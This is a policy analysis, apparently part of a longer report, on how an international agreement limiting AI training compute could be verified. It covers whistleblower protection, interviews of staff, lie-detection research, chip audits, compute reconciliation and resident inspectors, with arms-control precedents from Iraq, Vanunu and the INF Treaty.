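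Rotblat's own filter was to disregard anonymous reports and look into the background of anyone who gave a name. That would silence many of the people with the most to fear. The visits allow a compromise. The verifier knows who is speaking and can judge whether that person would have the information, while the employer sees only that everybody went.

Rewards also face a political objection, because states may see them as paying citizens to defect. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions rewards as an option but leaves them out of its draft treaty's whistleblower provisions. Governments might find it easier to accept a fund that replaces the salary, shares and pension that a whistleblower loses. Such a fund would attract fewer people than a reward, but it would not make anyone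 rich for making an accusation.

### Protection across borders

Mordechai Vanunu's case shows what can happen to someone who tells foreigners about a state's secret program. Vanunu had worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. In 1986 he gave the *Sunday Times* in London photographs and a detailed description of the center's weapons work. While the newspaper was still checking his story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel to Rome, where Israel's intelligence service abducted him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

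Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it, and no inspectors had a mandate to receive his evidence. A compute agreement would provide both rules whose breach could be reported and a body to receive the report. But his case also shows that living abroad does not make a whistleblower safe. The danger begins well before anyone has confirmed the report, so protection that started only when the verifier reached a finding would have come too late for him.

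His country's membership in the nuclear treaty would not have protected him either, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, neither the treaty nor the IAEA's inspection system protects an informant from retaliation by his own government. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed such protection in the late 1950s. Under their draft disarmament plan, the United Nations would regulate asylum for informants and their families, and no nation could punish anyone for supplying information.

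Asylum has to include families because a state that can't reach the whistleblower may be able to reach his parents or children. The United States has admitted people with sensitive knowledge before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered visas to as many as 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1951 Refugee Convention is a less certain basis for asylum. It protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but states might have to amend or supplement it to make clear that it covers persecution for reporting an AI violation.

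The harder problem is getting whistleblowers out of the country. A promise of asylum in Geneva or Singapore does little for an engineer whose government has taken away her passport. She could stay inside the verifier's office, as dissidents have done in embassies, but that would reveal what she had done while her family was still at home. It would be safer for the family to leave on an ordinary holiday before the verifier acts on her report, although the covert project would continue in the meantime, as it would during the wait for a round of visits.

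### What existing laws would cover

Laws written for AI whistleblowers cover few of the people who work for AI companies, and none was written with a compute agreement in mind. The table compares three existing laws with two bills that US senators introduced in 2025.

| Law or bill | Would it cover a breach of a compute limit? | Would it protect someone who tells a foreign or international body? |
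|---|---|---|
| US securities laws | Only if the breach also involved fraud, for example by misleading investors | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the breach also created a catastrophic danger or violated SB 53 itself | No |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Only if the breach also violated the AI Act | Yes for the EU's own authorities, but not in general for others |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably, if Congress had made the limit federal law | No |
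| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (bill) | Only if it involved a violation of US export controls | No |

Wilson and colleagues found in June 2025 that the United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI employees, although it had them for aviation, food safety, mining and nuclear power. AI employees had to rely on laws against financial misconduct. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, arguing in part that a company that breaks its public safety promises misleads its investors. By that logic, employees of a company that made no such promises would have no protection.

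The same study identifies a gap in US trade secret law. A US employee may reveal a trade secret to report a suspected violation, but only to a lawyer, to federal, state or local officials, or to a court under seal. International inspectors are not on this list, so an American engineer who described her company's training methods to a foreign verifier could face a lawsuit and, if the project was classified, a prosecution for espionage.

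California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, extended whistleblower protection only to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier AI companies. They may report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An electrician who wired a secret data center would not be protected, and a training run over an agreed cap is not in itself a catastrophic danger.

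The EU covers more people, since the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to anyone who reports violations of the Act, including contractors and suppliers' staff. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel through which insiders can report directly to its AI Office. This is the closest existing model for reporting to an international verifier, because an employee in France or Poland can use it to reach an authority beyond their national government. But the Act does not cap the compute used in training. A company must notify the Commission about a model trained with more than 10^25 operations but may then continue, so an employee could report a missing notification as a violation, but not the size of the run.

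The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or specific threats to public safety, to the government or within their company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs. If Congress turned a compute limit into federal law, reports of a breach would probably qualify. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines, much as the SEC does. A warehouse manager in a third country could collect a reward for evidence about smuggled chips, but the United States could not protect him from his own government.

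A compute agreement could close most of these gaps by requiring members to pass two laws. The first would make the compute limit binding in domestic law, and the second would add the verifier to the list of bodies to which employees may make disclosures. The first law would also help whistleblowers in the 44 American states that forbid employers to dismiss people for disclosures in the public interest. Wilson and colleagues note that courts in those states have asked whistleblowers to name a specific law that someone broke.

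These remedies would be slow even with better coverage. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, who reported problems at Boeing. The official investigation of his retaliation complaint took nearly four years, and three more passed before he gave a deposition, during which he took his own life. They recommend letting whistleblowers go to federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided within 180 days. Even 180 days is longer than the five months the warehouse needs for its training run. Employment law can eventually compensate someone for a lost job, but a person deciding whether to speak this week has to trust the reporting channel itself.

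Many employees do not know which reporting channels they have. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI worker reported not knowing of any government channel and thinking that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Others may turn first to a manager, as about 75 percent of 2021 SEC whistleblower award recipients had done. Reporting to a manager makes sense when a single department is hiding something from the company's leadership, but if the leadership or the government ordered the violation, it warns people who can destroy the evidence. A program for a compute agreement should therefore never require staff to report internally first, and it should tell them so during the first visit.

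### A draft article

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, under a coalition led by the United States and China. A section of its tenth article protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else who in good faith provides credible information about a violation, including a planned one. Family members and close associates receive the same protection. People may report, among other things, hidden chips, undeclared data centers, banned training and false declarations.

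Member states must prevent all retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and violence. Confidentiality agreements cannot block a protected report. The coalition's technical body must run secure channels that allow anonymous reports, and member states must connect their own channels to them. Member states must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, issue travel documents that guarantee safe passage, and coordinate their travel.

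The draft article on whistleblowers goes further than any of the existing laws, mainly because it protects people who report to a foreign or international body. Its main weakness is that it relies on governments to restrain themselves, and a state that has secretly broken the agreement has little reason to obey this article. The draft therefore makes retaliation a separate violation, which gives other states a second reason to act if an informant is arrested. This works only if someone notices the arrest. Regular visits would help here too, because the verifier would see that an engineer who reported something in March was missing in September. The verifier would get no such warning if the engineer had reported anonymously.

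The draft also contains a conflict that negotiators would have to resolve. Under the whistleblower section, the technical body must protect informants' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. Two paragraphs later, the article requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, under a rule that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Read literally, this means each government would receive its own engineers' reports about its secret projects. Even a report without a name might identify the informant through details that only a few people knew.

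An exception for whistleblowers' reports would solve this, but one of the two leading powers would then sometimes not know what the technical body had heard about it. The draft also protects people who report directly to a member state, so the Chinese engineer could go to the Americans instead. Other countries would then receive her report as a claim by a rival government, which they would have more reason to doubt.

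## What can interviews of personnel reveal?

A whistleblower program depends on someone deciding to report, whereas interviews let the verifier choose whom to ask. The idea goes back to January 1956, when Lewis Bohn proposed in a RAND memorandum that inspectors could police an arms agreement by questioning officials with lie detectors. He later called this "knowledge detection".

*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a study for the US Department of Defense, explains why Bohn's method was attractive. The Soviet Union was unlikely to let enough inspectors travel around its territory, but the method required access only to selected scientists, officers and politicians whose jobs would make them aware of secret weapons work. Inspectors would question some of them regularly, probably at random. A suspicious answer would show inspectors where to look, so they would need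 fewer site visits, but it would not prove a violation. People also know about plans, which leave little physical evidence.

Orlansky saw two ways this could fail. A government could keep its leaders ignorant of the violation so that they could honestly deny it. And a leader who misled foreigners for what he took to be his country's good might show no sign of lying. The first problem is familiar from large companies, where a chief executive might not know that the warehouse exists. Technicians and purchasing staff are harder to keep ignorant because they have to do the work.

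### How an account gives a violation away

Interviews are usually most useful when they reveal a contradiction. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist Aldert Vrij and his colleagues interviewed pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together in a restaurant, questioning each person separately. Some pairs had done so and others had only agreed on a story. The liars had prepared for the obvious questions. When the interviewers asked where things were in the room and had each person draw it, the liars' answers matched less well, and the researchers could classify up to 80 percent of people correctly. An inspector could similarly ask two engineers who say they ran the same job in March to sketch the machine hall, or to name the fault that delayed them the most.

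An account can also conflict with records. In 1995, UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, but the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. That July, Iraq admitted it had produced biological weapons agents. For the warehouse, the conflicting record might be an invoice for cooling equipment or a roster of electricians working nights at an address with no declared servers.

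Finally, interviews can reveal that people lack the expertise their supposed jobs require. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which would be unusual enough to deserve a closer look. An interviewer could ask the people who supposedly ran the simulations how they tested their forecasts and who used them. The company could hire real meteorologists to pose as these people, but the meteorologists would then know about the deception too.

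### An interview, step by step

Scher and Thiergart estimate that interviews could be ready in less than a year. The proposals for AI agreements, together with experience from arms control and police work, suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. The verifier compiles its own list of staff from payrolls, building-access records, suppliers' invoices and technical papers. It chooses some interviewees at random and others for their jobs, and gives the company little notice.
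2. The interviews take place on neutral ground, with guarantees of the interviewees' safety, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.
3. Each person comes without a manager or government official. The interviewer may be a citizen of a third country, an option that Baker and colleagues raise for a national verification office.
4. The two sides have agreed on the subjects in advance. The interviewer may ask which machines someone worked on, when and with whom, but not how a training method works.
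5. Colleagues answer the same questions at the same time in separate rooms, so that nobody can brief the next person.
6. The interviewer asks for a full account before showing any records, compares the two, and asks the person to explain any conflict. If the conflict remains, inspectors go and look.

Wasil and colleagues note that a cheater could evade inspections of AI developers by finishing the work in an organization that is not registered as one. The agreement would therefore have to give the verifier access to staff at construction firms, equipment suppliers and other companies that might host a covert project, as well as at AI companies.

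Wasil and colleagues favor semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. Too much freedom makes interviews hard to compare. According to Orlansky, interviewers reporting on identical material typically agreed only 40 to 80 percent of the time, and he recommended standard questions tested in advance. But a company will learn standard questions after the first round and coach its staff. The verifier could get around this by agreeing on several hundred questions and drawing a different selection each time.

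Written statements would give interviewers specific claims to test. Scher discusses a rule under which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a declaration that their organization is doing no forbidden research. He thinks this would be ineffective on its own against a competent cheater. But interviewers could ask each signatory what she had checked before signing, and one who had signed whatever her manager gave her would have trouble answering.

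### How many people to question

Suppose an organization has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom know of a violation, and the verifier interviews 60 people at random. Each interviewee has a 5 percent chance of being someone who knows, so the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. (The exact figure is nearly 96 percent, because the verifier doesn't interview anyone twice.)

An interviewee who knows about a violation may not reveal it. If 5 percent of interviewees know and each gives it away in 10 percent of interviews, the chance that any one interview exposes it is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one of 60 interviews exposes it is then 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 percent.

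The verifier can improve its chances by choosing people whose jobs bring them close to the chips. Suppose it picks its 60 interviewees from 200 people who work in purchasing, construction and cluster operations, 40 of whom know about the violation. It can also repeat the interviews with newly selected people every quarter. The table shows the effect of each change, and of coaching that cuts the chance of a slip from 10 to 2 percent.

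| Who is in the pool | Chance that someone who knows gives it away | Detection in one round of 60 | Detection in four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff, 5% of whom know | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| The 200 closest to the chips, 20% of whom know | 10% | 70% | 99% |
| All 1,000 staff, 5% of whom know | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| The 200 closest to the chips, 20% of whom know | 2% | 21% | 62% |

One well-aimed round is about as useful as four random ones. It is also faster, which matters because only one or two quarterly rounds would fall within the five months that the warehouse needs for its training run. But if the verifier interviews only the obvious people, the cheater can easily keep them ignorant and use others, so the verifier should still choose some interviewees at random.

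The 99 percent figure is too optimistic because the same coaching may work on everyone, just as the same vetting may work on all potential whistleblowers. If a cheater keeps all 50 people off the staff list, interviews have no chance of detecting the cheating, so the verifier may gain more from an hour comparing the list with payrolls than from another interview.

Interviews also produce false leads, because honest people sometimes mix up months or buildings. If 5 percent of interviews with people who know of no violation produce an apparent contradiction, a random round of 60 yields about three false leads. Even in a company that is cheating, the same round would yield only 0.3 real leads on average, so about nine leads in ten would be false. The verifier needs the right to check deliveries and visit buildings afterwards, or it will be unable to confirm or dismiss the leads.

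### Can an interviewer tell who is lying?

Most people are bad at spotting lies from someone's manner. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published a meta-analysis of 206 papers with more than 24,000 participants. On average, participants judged 54 percent of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, and professionals such as police officers did no better than students. A verifier should therefore give very little weight to an inspector's impression that somebody seemed evasive.

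A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. These are signs of arousal, from which the examiner has to infer lying, but an honest person may also show them when upset by the accusation or embarrassed about something unrelated. Orlansky found that the US Department of Defense had carried out about 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years without collecting the data to show whether they worked. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency still require the test for all their staff.

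In 2003, the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident do much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when the people tested have no training in how to beat them. It also concluded that polygraphs are too inaccurate for security screening. In its report's hypothetical example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. If the threshold were set so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

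Scher argues that even weak signals could be useful if they prompt further investigation, which was also Bohn's view. The more sensitive test in the council's example catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly fails 16 percent of honest people. In one round of 60 interviews, about ten people would fail at a company with no violation, and between 11 and 12 would be expected to fail at the company where 5 percent of staff know of one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the result would hardly help the verifier tell the two companies apart. Questioning more people would sharpen the comparison, as Bohn and Orlansky thought, but only if the verifier knew the false-alarm rate among honest employees of a foreign company, which nobody has measured.

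Better questioning has produced larger gains than better instruments. In a 2006 experiment, Maria Hartwig and her colleagues trained Swedish police trainees to hold back evidence when interviewing mock suspects. Some suspects had stolen a wallet and others had handled the same objects innocently, so there was evidence against both. The trained interviewers asked for a free account, then about details related to the evidence, and only then revealed the evidence. Innocent suspects tended to mention the incriminating details unprompted, while guilty ones avoided or denied them and so contradicted the evidence. Trained interviewers judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for untrained ones.

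The purchasing manager in the warehouse case would face the same choice. If the inspector opens with the cooling invoice, the manager can invent a cancelled project to explain it. If she first asks him to list every site for which he bought cooling equipment last year, an innocent manager will probably include the warehouse, while one with something to hide has to decide whether to omit it without knowing what evidence she has. The technique requires the verifier to have the invoice already, so it works best alongside other checks and is of little use against a project the verifier knows nothing about.

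Newer research supports the same conclusion. When Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023) told participants to judge whether a statement was true only by how detailed it was, accuracy rose to between 59 and 79 percent, depending on the study. A machine-learning system that Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) tested on written statements was right about two-thirds of the time. Both results are better than intuition, but a ministry preparing its staff for an inspection can give them plenty of details to learn. Participants in such experiments also have little at stake and no government coaching them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real inspections.

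### The right to interview, and what happened in Iraq

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex already gives inspectors the right to interview the staff of a facility they are inspecting, in the presence of representatives of the inspected state. If the state objects that a question is irrelevant, the inspectors can insist on asking it in writing, and they can record a refusal to answer in their report. After an alleged chemical attack, they can also interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, according to the text that the legal website Acts Online reproduces in *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*.

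A government official's presence at an interview may matter little when the subject is a valve or a storage tank, but it matters a great deal when that government may have ordered a violation. The UN Security Council tried to solve this problem in November 2002, when it sent inspectors back to Iraq to look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Resolution 1441 gave the UN inspectors and the IAEA private access to anyone they wished to interview, in a place of their choice and without Iraqi observers if they preferred. They could also take interviewees and their families out of the country.

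The interviewees themselves resisted private interviews. On January 27, 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of the Iraqi directorate that dealt with the inspectors. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Perhaps for the same reason, scientists approached by the IAEA at first agreed to private interviews only if they could tape them and keep the tape. Although a private interview protects someone who wants to talk, it can endanger someone who reveals nothing but cannot prove it.

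Pressure on Iraq had some effect. By March 7, Blix's team had asked 38 people for interviews and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The American government wanted the inspectors to interview scientists abroad. Blix had been reluctant, and said in December that his team would not abduct anybody and was not a defection agency. In March he told the council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and that he would soon request interviews outside the country. The inspectors left on March 18, before any such interviews took place, and the invasion began two days later.

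The interviews that did take place helped the inspectors. The IAEA used them, along with design documents and purchase records, to investigate thousands of aluminum tubes that the United States suspected were for uranium centrifuges. It found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. In February, Iraq also gave the UN team the names of 83 people who, it said, had helped to destroy chemical weapons in 1991. Few records of that destruction existed, but inspectors could have tested Iraq's claim against separate accounts from dozens of participants. Blix called the list useful, but the inspectors had little time to use it.

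American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, so many of the scientists who had seemed evasive had been telling the truth about the main question, although they had not told everything. In June 2003, the centrifuge scientist Mahdi Obeidi handed over blueprints and parts that he had buried in his garden in 1991 and that years of inspections had not uncovered. A compute agreement should therefore distinguish between a government that obstructs interviews, which can count as a breach, and an employee who is too frightened to attend one. Making interviews routine, like the visits in a whistleblower program, would also avoid the problem in Baghdad, where an invitation to an interview singled a person out.

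### Secrets, coercion and better lie detectors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state fears that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less safe. This tradeoff is hard to manage in interviews because nobody can review an engineer's answers in advance. An agreed list of subjects helps, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that disputed questions be put in writing. But writing the questions down gives the company time to prepare its answers, so the verifier should save this procedure for questions that concern real secrets.

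Scher suggests that an interviewee's home country might oversee the interview to guard against interviewer misconduct. If the overseer can hear the answers, this brings back the official minder that Resolution 1441 tried to remove. One compromise would let an official watch through a window without sound. The official could see that nobody threatened the interviewee or kept her for hours, but couldn't hear her answers.

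Interviews also endanger people who never chose to take a risk. A whistleblower decides to speak and can move her family to safety first, whereas a manager may contradict an invoice without meaning to. His government may then punish him for incompetence or suspect that he did it on purpose. The draft treaty on superintelligence protects people who provide information in good faith, which might not include him. A compute agreement could extend that protection to anyone whose answers help expose a violation, whatever the person intended. The verifier could also conceal which answer was useful by continuing its scheduled interviews and basing its accusation on what inspectors later find at the site.

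Proposals differ on whether to develop better lie detection. Scher lists it as something governments could sponsor, since it would make interviews and even leaders' public statements more credible, though he warns that some of the methods he lists could serve political repression. Baker and colleagues agree that it could make interviews more robust but recommend against developing it because it could be abused. Their position seems stronger for a compute agreement, because the inspected party would get the technology too. An employer with a reliable lie detector could question every engineer who had spoken to the verifier and find out who had disclosed a violation.

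## What can an auditor inside a laboratory or data center check?

Unlike an interviewer, who relies on what staff say, an embedded auditor can check their statements against the data center's machines and records. Much of the job is counting the chips, calculating how much computing they could have done, and checking whether the company's declarations account for it.

### Counting chips

The auditor starts with a register listing the serial number and location of each declared chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how a visiting inspector would check such records. The company first provides its inventory, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspector. The inspector then picks chips at random, compares their serial numbers with the register, photographs them and reports any discrepancies. A resident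 auditor could follow the same steps more often.

The sample of chips can be small. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips are missing or fake, checking 299 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 20,000 are missing, 14 random checks are enough for the same chance.

Inspectors need to be able to recognize fake equipment. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore advises inspectors to check everyone's credentials, look for signs of tampering on the labels and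 confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with its built-in secret key. A resident auditor is also harder to fool, because the fake servers would have to draw power, break down and be repaired like real ones for months.

The register also has to account for chips that leave. In the warehouse case, the company reported 20,000 H100s as defective and destroyed within a year. The same paper cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. Even a failure rate ten times as high would leave 15,500 of the 20,000 unexplained. The auditor could also ask to watch the next batch being shredded.

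### Reading records and asking questions

Chips need buildings, cooling, cables and people, all of which leave records. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing an organization's finances to check whether its cash flows add up, and getting information from companies that supply data center components. An auditor might find, for example, that a company has bought far more network cable than its declared sites could use. A company can forge invoices, but Baker and colleagues point out that this is harder when its staff can safely report it.

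An auditor can track staff moves by reading the payroll and door-badge records every month. The auditor would notice, for example, if 30 cluster engineers transferred to a subsidiary with no declared chips, or if they still drew salaries but no longer came to the office.

Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so research often leaves written records. The auditor would search these for signs of undeclared work, such as a chart from a training run that nobody declared, or code configured for a cluster that is not on the register. The auditor can also ask about discrepancies before anyone has prepared an answer. For example, if the schedule lists a row of servers as idle but their fans are roaring, the auditor can ask the technician standing next to them why.

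In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend similar access for auditors who would check AI companies' safety and security claims, including access to compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, classes physical inspection of data centers as deployable now. These judgments can both be right, because counting chips is much easier than making sure that a skilled company is not deceiving the auditor about what the chips do.

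### Reconciling a month of computing

Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Real workloads reach only part of that speed because chips wait for data and for one another. The fraction they reach is called utilization, and the auditor assumes 40 percent. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the chips should have done

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

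The company's declared jobs add up to 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which is 1.4 × 10^25, or about 13 percent, less than the expected total. Roughly 13,000 chips running all month could account for the difference. At that pace, a secret training run would pass a cap of 10^26 operations in a little over seven months.

There are many innocent explanations. Some chips may have been idle between jobs, or broken. The company may have left out small experiments, or training runs that crashed and lost their latest work. Its declared jobs may also have run at less than 40 percent, especially if many of the chips were handling users' questions and were lightly used at night.

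To find out, the auditor would switch from operations to chip-hours, which are easier to trace. The site had 72 million of them in the month, and the gap corresponds to about 9.5 million. He would then ask for:

1. The log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Every chip-hour should appear there as part of a job, as idle time or as time out of service.
2. Power readings for the racks that the log lists as idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under load and much less at rest, so 13,000 busy chips would add several megawatts. A meter on one rack can usually show whether the chips in it were working at all.
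3. Repair tickets and orders for spare parts, to compare with the hours listed as out of service.
4. A repeat of a few minutes of each large job, to see how fast it runs. Baker and colleagues point out that undeclared work can make declared jobs look slower than necessary, or make the chips use more power than those jobs need.

Suppose the log lists 6 million idle hours, 1.5 million hours of repairs and 1 million hours lost to crashed runs, and it matches the other records. About 1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, or 1.4 percent of the month. At 40 percent utilization, that is enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the original gap. The auditor might accept a gap this size for one month, but not every month.

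The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

| Assumed utilization | Expected operations | Gap, with 9.0 × 10^25 declared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | −1.2 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 11.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 13.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

A difference of five percentage points in utilization is enough to make the gap vanish or nearly double. At 30 percent, the company has declared more work than its chips could have done, which is also suspicious because it may have exaggerated its declared jobs or used chips elsewhere. A company with something to hide will argue for a low figure, so the auditor should measure utilization instead of accepting an estimate. A resident auditor has an advantage over a visiting one here, because someone who has seen the cluster average 41 percent for six months will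 ask why it has dropped to 35 percent.

A company's computing records can balance even if it is cheating, because it can overstate a declared job to cover a secret one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the company claimed nearly 25 trillion tokens instead, the extra tokens would account for a secret job of 1.4 × 10^25 operations. To catch this, the auditor has to examine the training data and the copies of the model saved during training, and have the company re-run a stretch of the training that the auditor picks at random.

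Chip-hours also have the advantage of not depending on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so 9.5 million hidden chip-hours could yield 2.7 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.4 × 10^25.

Some computing will always go unexplained. Baker and colleagues think that checks made from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing, and that such a share will become harder to tolerate as the number of chips grows and AI needs less computing for the same result. An unexplained 1.4 percent equals the output of 1,400 chips at this site and would equal the output of 14,000 at a site ten times as large.

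### Access to the whole laboratory

The most ambitious recent proposal is whole-lab inspection, described in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff in each other's leading AI companies and data centers, where they could examine equipment and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on how the company uses its chips. They could see about as much as the company's own head of information security.

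According to the commentary, this would need little new equipment because AI companies already save logs of their experiments, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could not read all of this material, so they would direct AI systems, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, to search it and pass possible violations to a person.

The commentary argues that inspectors could enforce much more than a cap on computing:

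- To stop AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were for research into more capable models. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended and forbid them to start training runs.
- To limit post-training, the later training that sharpens a model's skills, they would measure how much a model had improved and look at which skills the training data targeted. Medicine might be on the permitted list, for example.
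- They could confirm that a data center had equipment suited only to running finished models, or that a switch for shutting down AI systems worked.

The commentary's confidence seems justified for a large training run. A job that occupies 20,000 chips for months shows up in the scheduler, the electricity bill and the messages of the engineers who run it. Rules about the purpose of research are much harder to enforce. A new method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether to allow it. Such wide access would also expose trade secrets, although the commentary argues that states can already steal most of them.

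A company could instruct its own AI to overlook certain files when searching the archive, so the verifier would do better to bring a search tool from outside. The verifier could test that tool by planting a few fake violations in the archive and counting how many the tool finds.

Scher covers much of the same material but trusts automation more. His catalog of ways to verify limits on AI research includes full-time auditors inside companies that are likely to do restricted work. He gives higher priority to AI-assisted code review, in which an AI screens all of a company's code and might report only its findings, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would then not need to read the code themselves. It is difficult to prove to outsiders that the review takes place every time and that nobody can trick the AI.

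Scher would also put monitoring software on employees' work devices. Companies already use such software to prevent leaks, but here outside inspectors would oversee it. An engineer can get around it with a private laptop, so Scher suggests that staff with the most sensitive jobs could work in secure rooms where personal devices are banned. The regular declarations signed by at least five employees are modeled on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements.

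An auditor has to read code if the agreement restricts research as well as large training runs. Scher cites an analysis of the methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created around half of them on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. The original gap in the reconciliation would be enough for some 14,000 such experiments. Counting operations therefore can't enforce a ban on research, though an auditor may still notice the results. Someone who develops a forbidden method on a few hidden chips will probably want to use it on a large cluster, and Scher proposes reviewing all large training runs for unfamiliar methods.

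### Inspectors in residence

The best-known resident inspectors work at American nuclear power plants. Before the resident program began, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traveled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors. They spent the rest preparing for visits and writing them up.

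Today each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all. The NRC says a typical morning starts in the control room, where the operators report on the state of the plant, and continues at the "Plan of the Day" meeting with plant officials. Later the inspectors may read logbooks, watch tests and repairs, or check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They sometimes come in at night or on weekends. They also take safety complaints from employees.

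Almost all of this has an equivalent in a data center. The job schedule corresponds to the nuclear plant's plan of the day, and the repair tickets to its list of known problems. The auditor would learn what a normal week looks like and would be there when something unusual happened. But nuclear inspectors work for the government that licenses the plant. They look mainly for neglect and error, and nobody expects them to uncover a secret program run by their own state.

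Building a force of resident inspectors took years, even with government backing. A trial began in 1974 with two inspectors for four reactor sites. Scher writes that every plant has had residents since 1978, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that the agency assigned only 20 inspectors that year and did not cover every operating site until 1981. In September 1979, the NRC had 40 residents, nine short of its goal, partly because the accident at Three Mile Island that March had drawn staff away.

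The closest precedent between rivals is the monitoring of a missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that included the SS-20, which the Soviet Union had assembled there. The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to watch the factory around the clock for up to 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Utah. The Americans could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official history.

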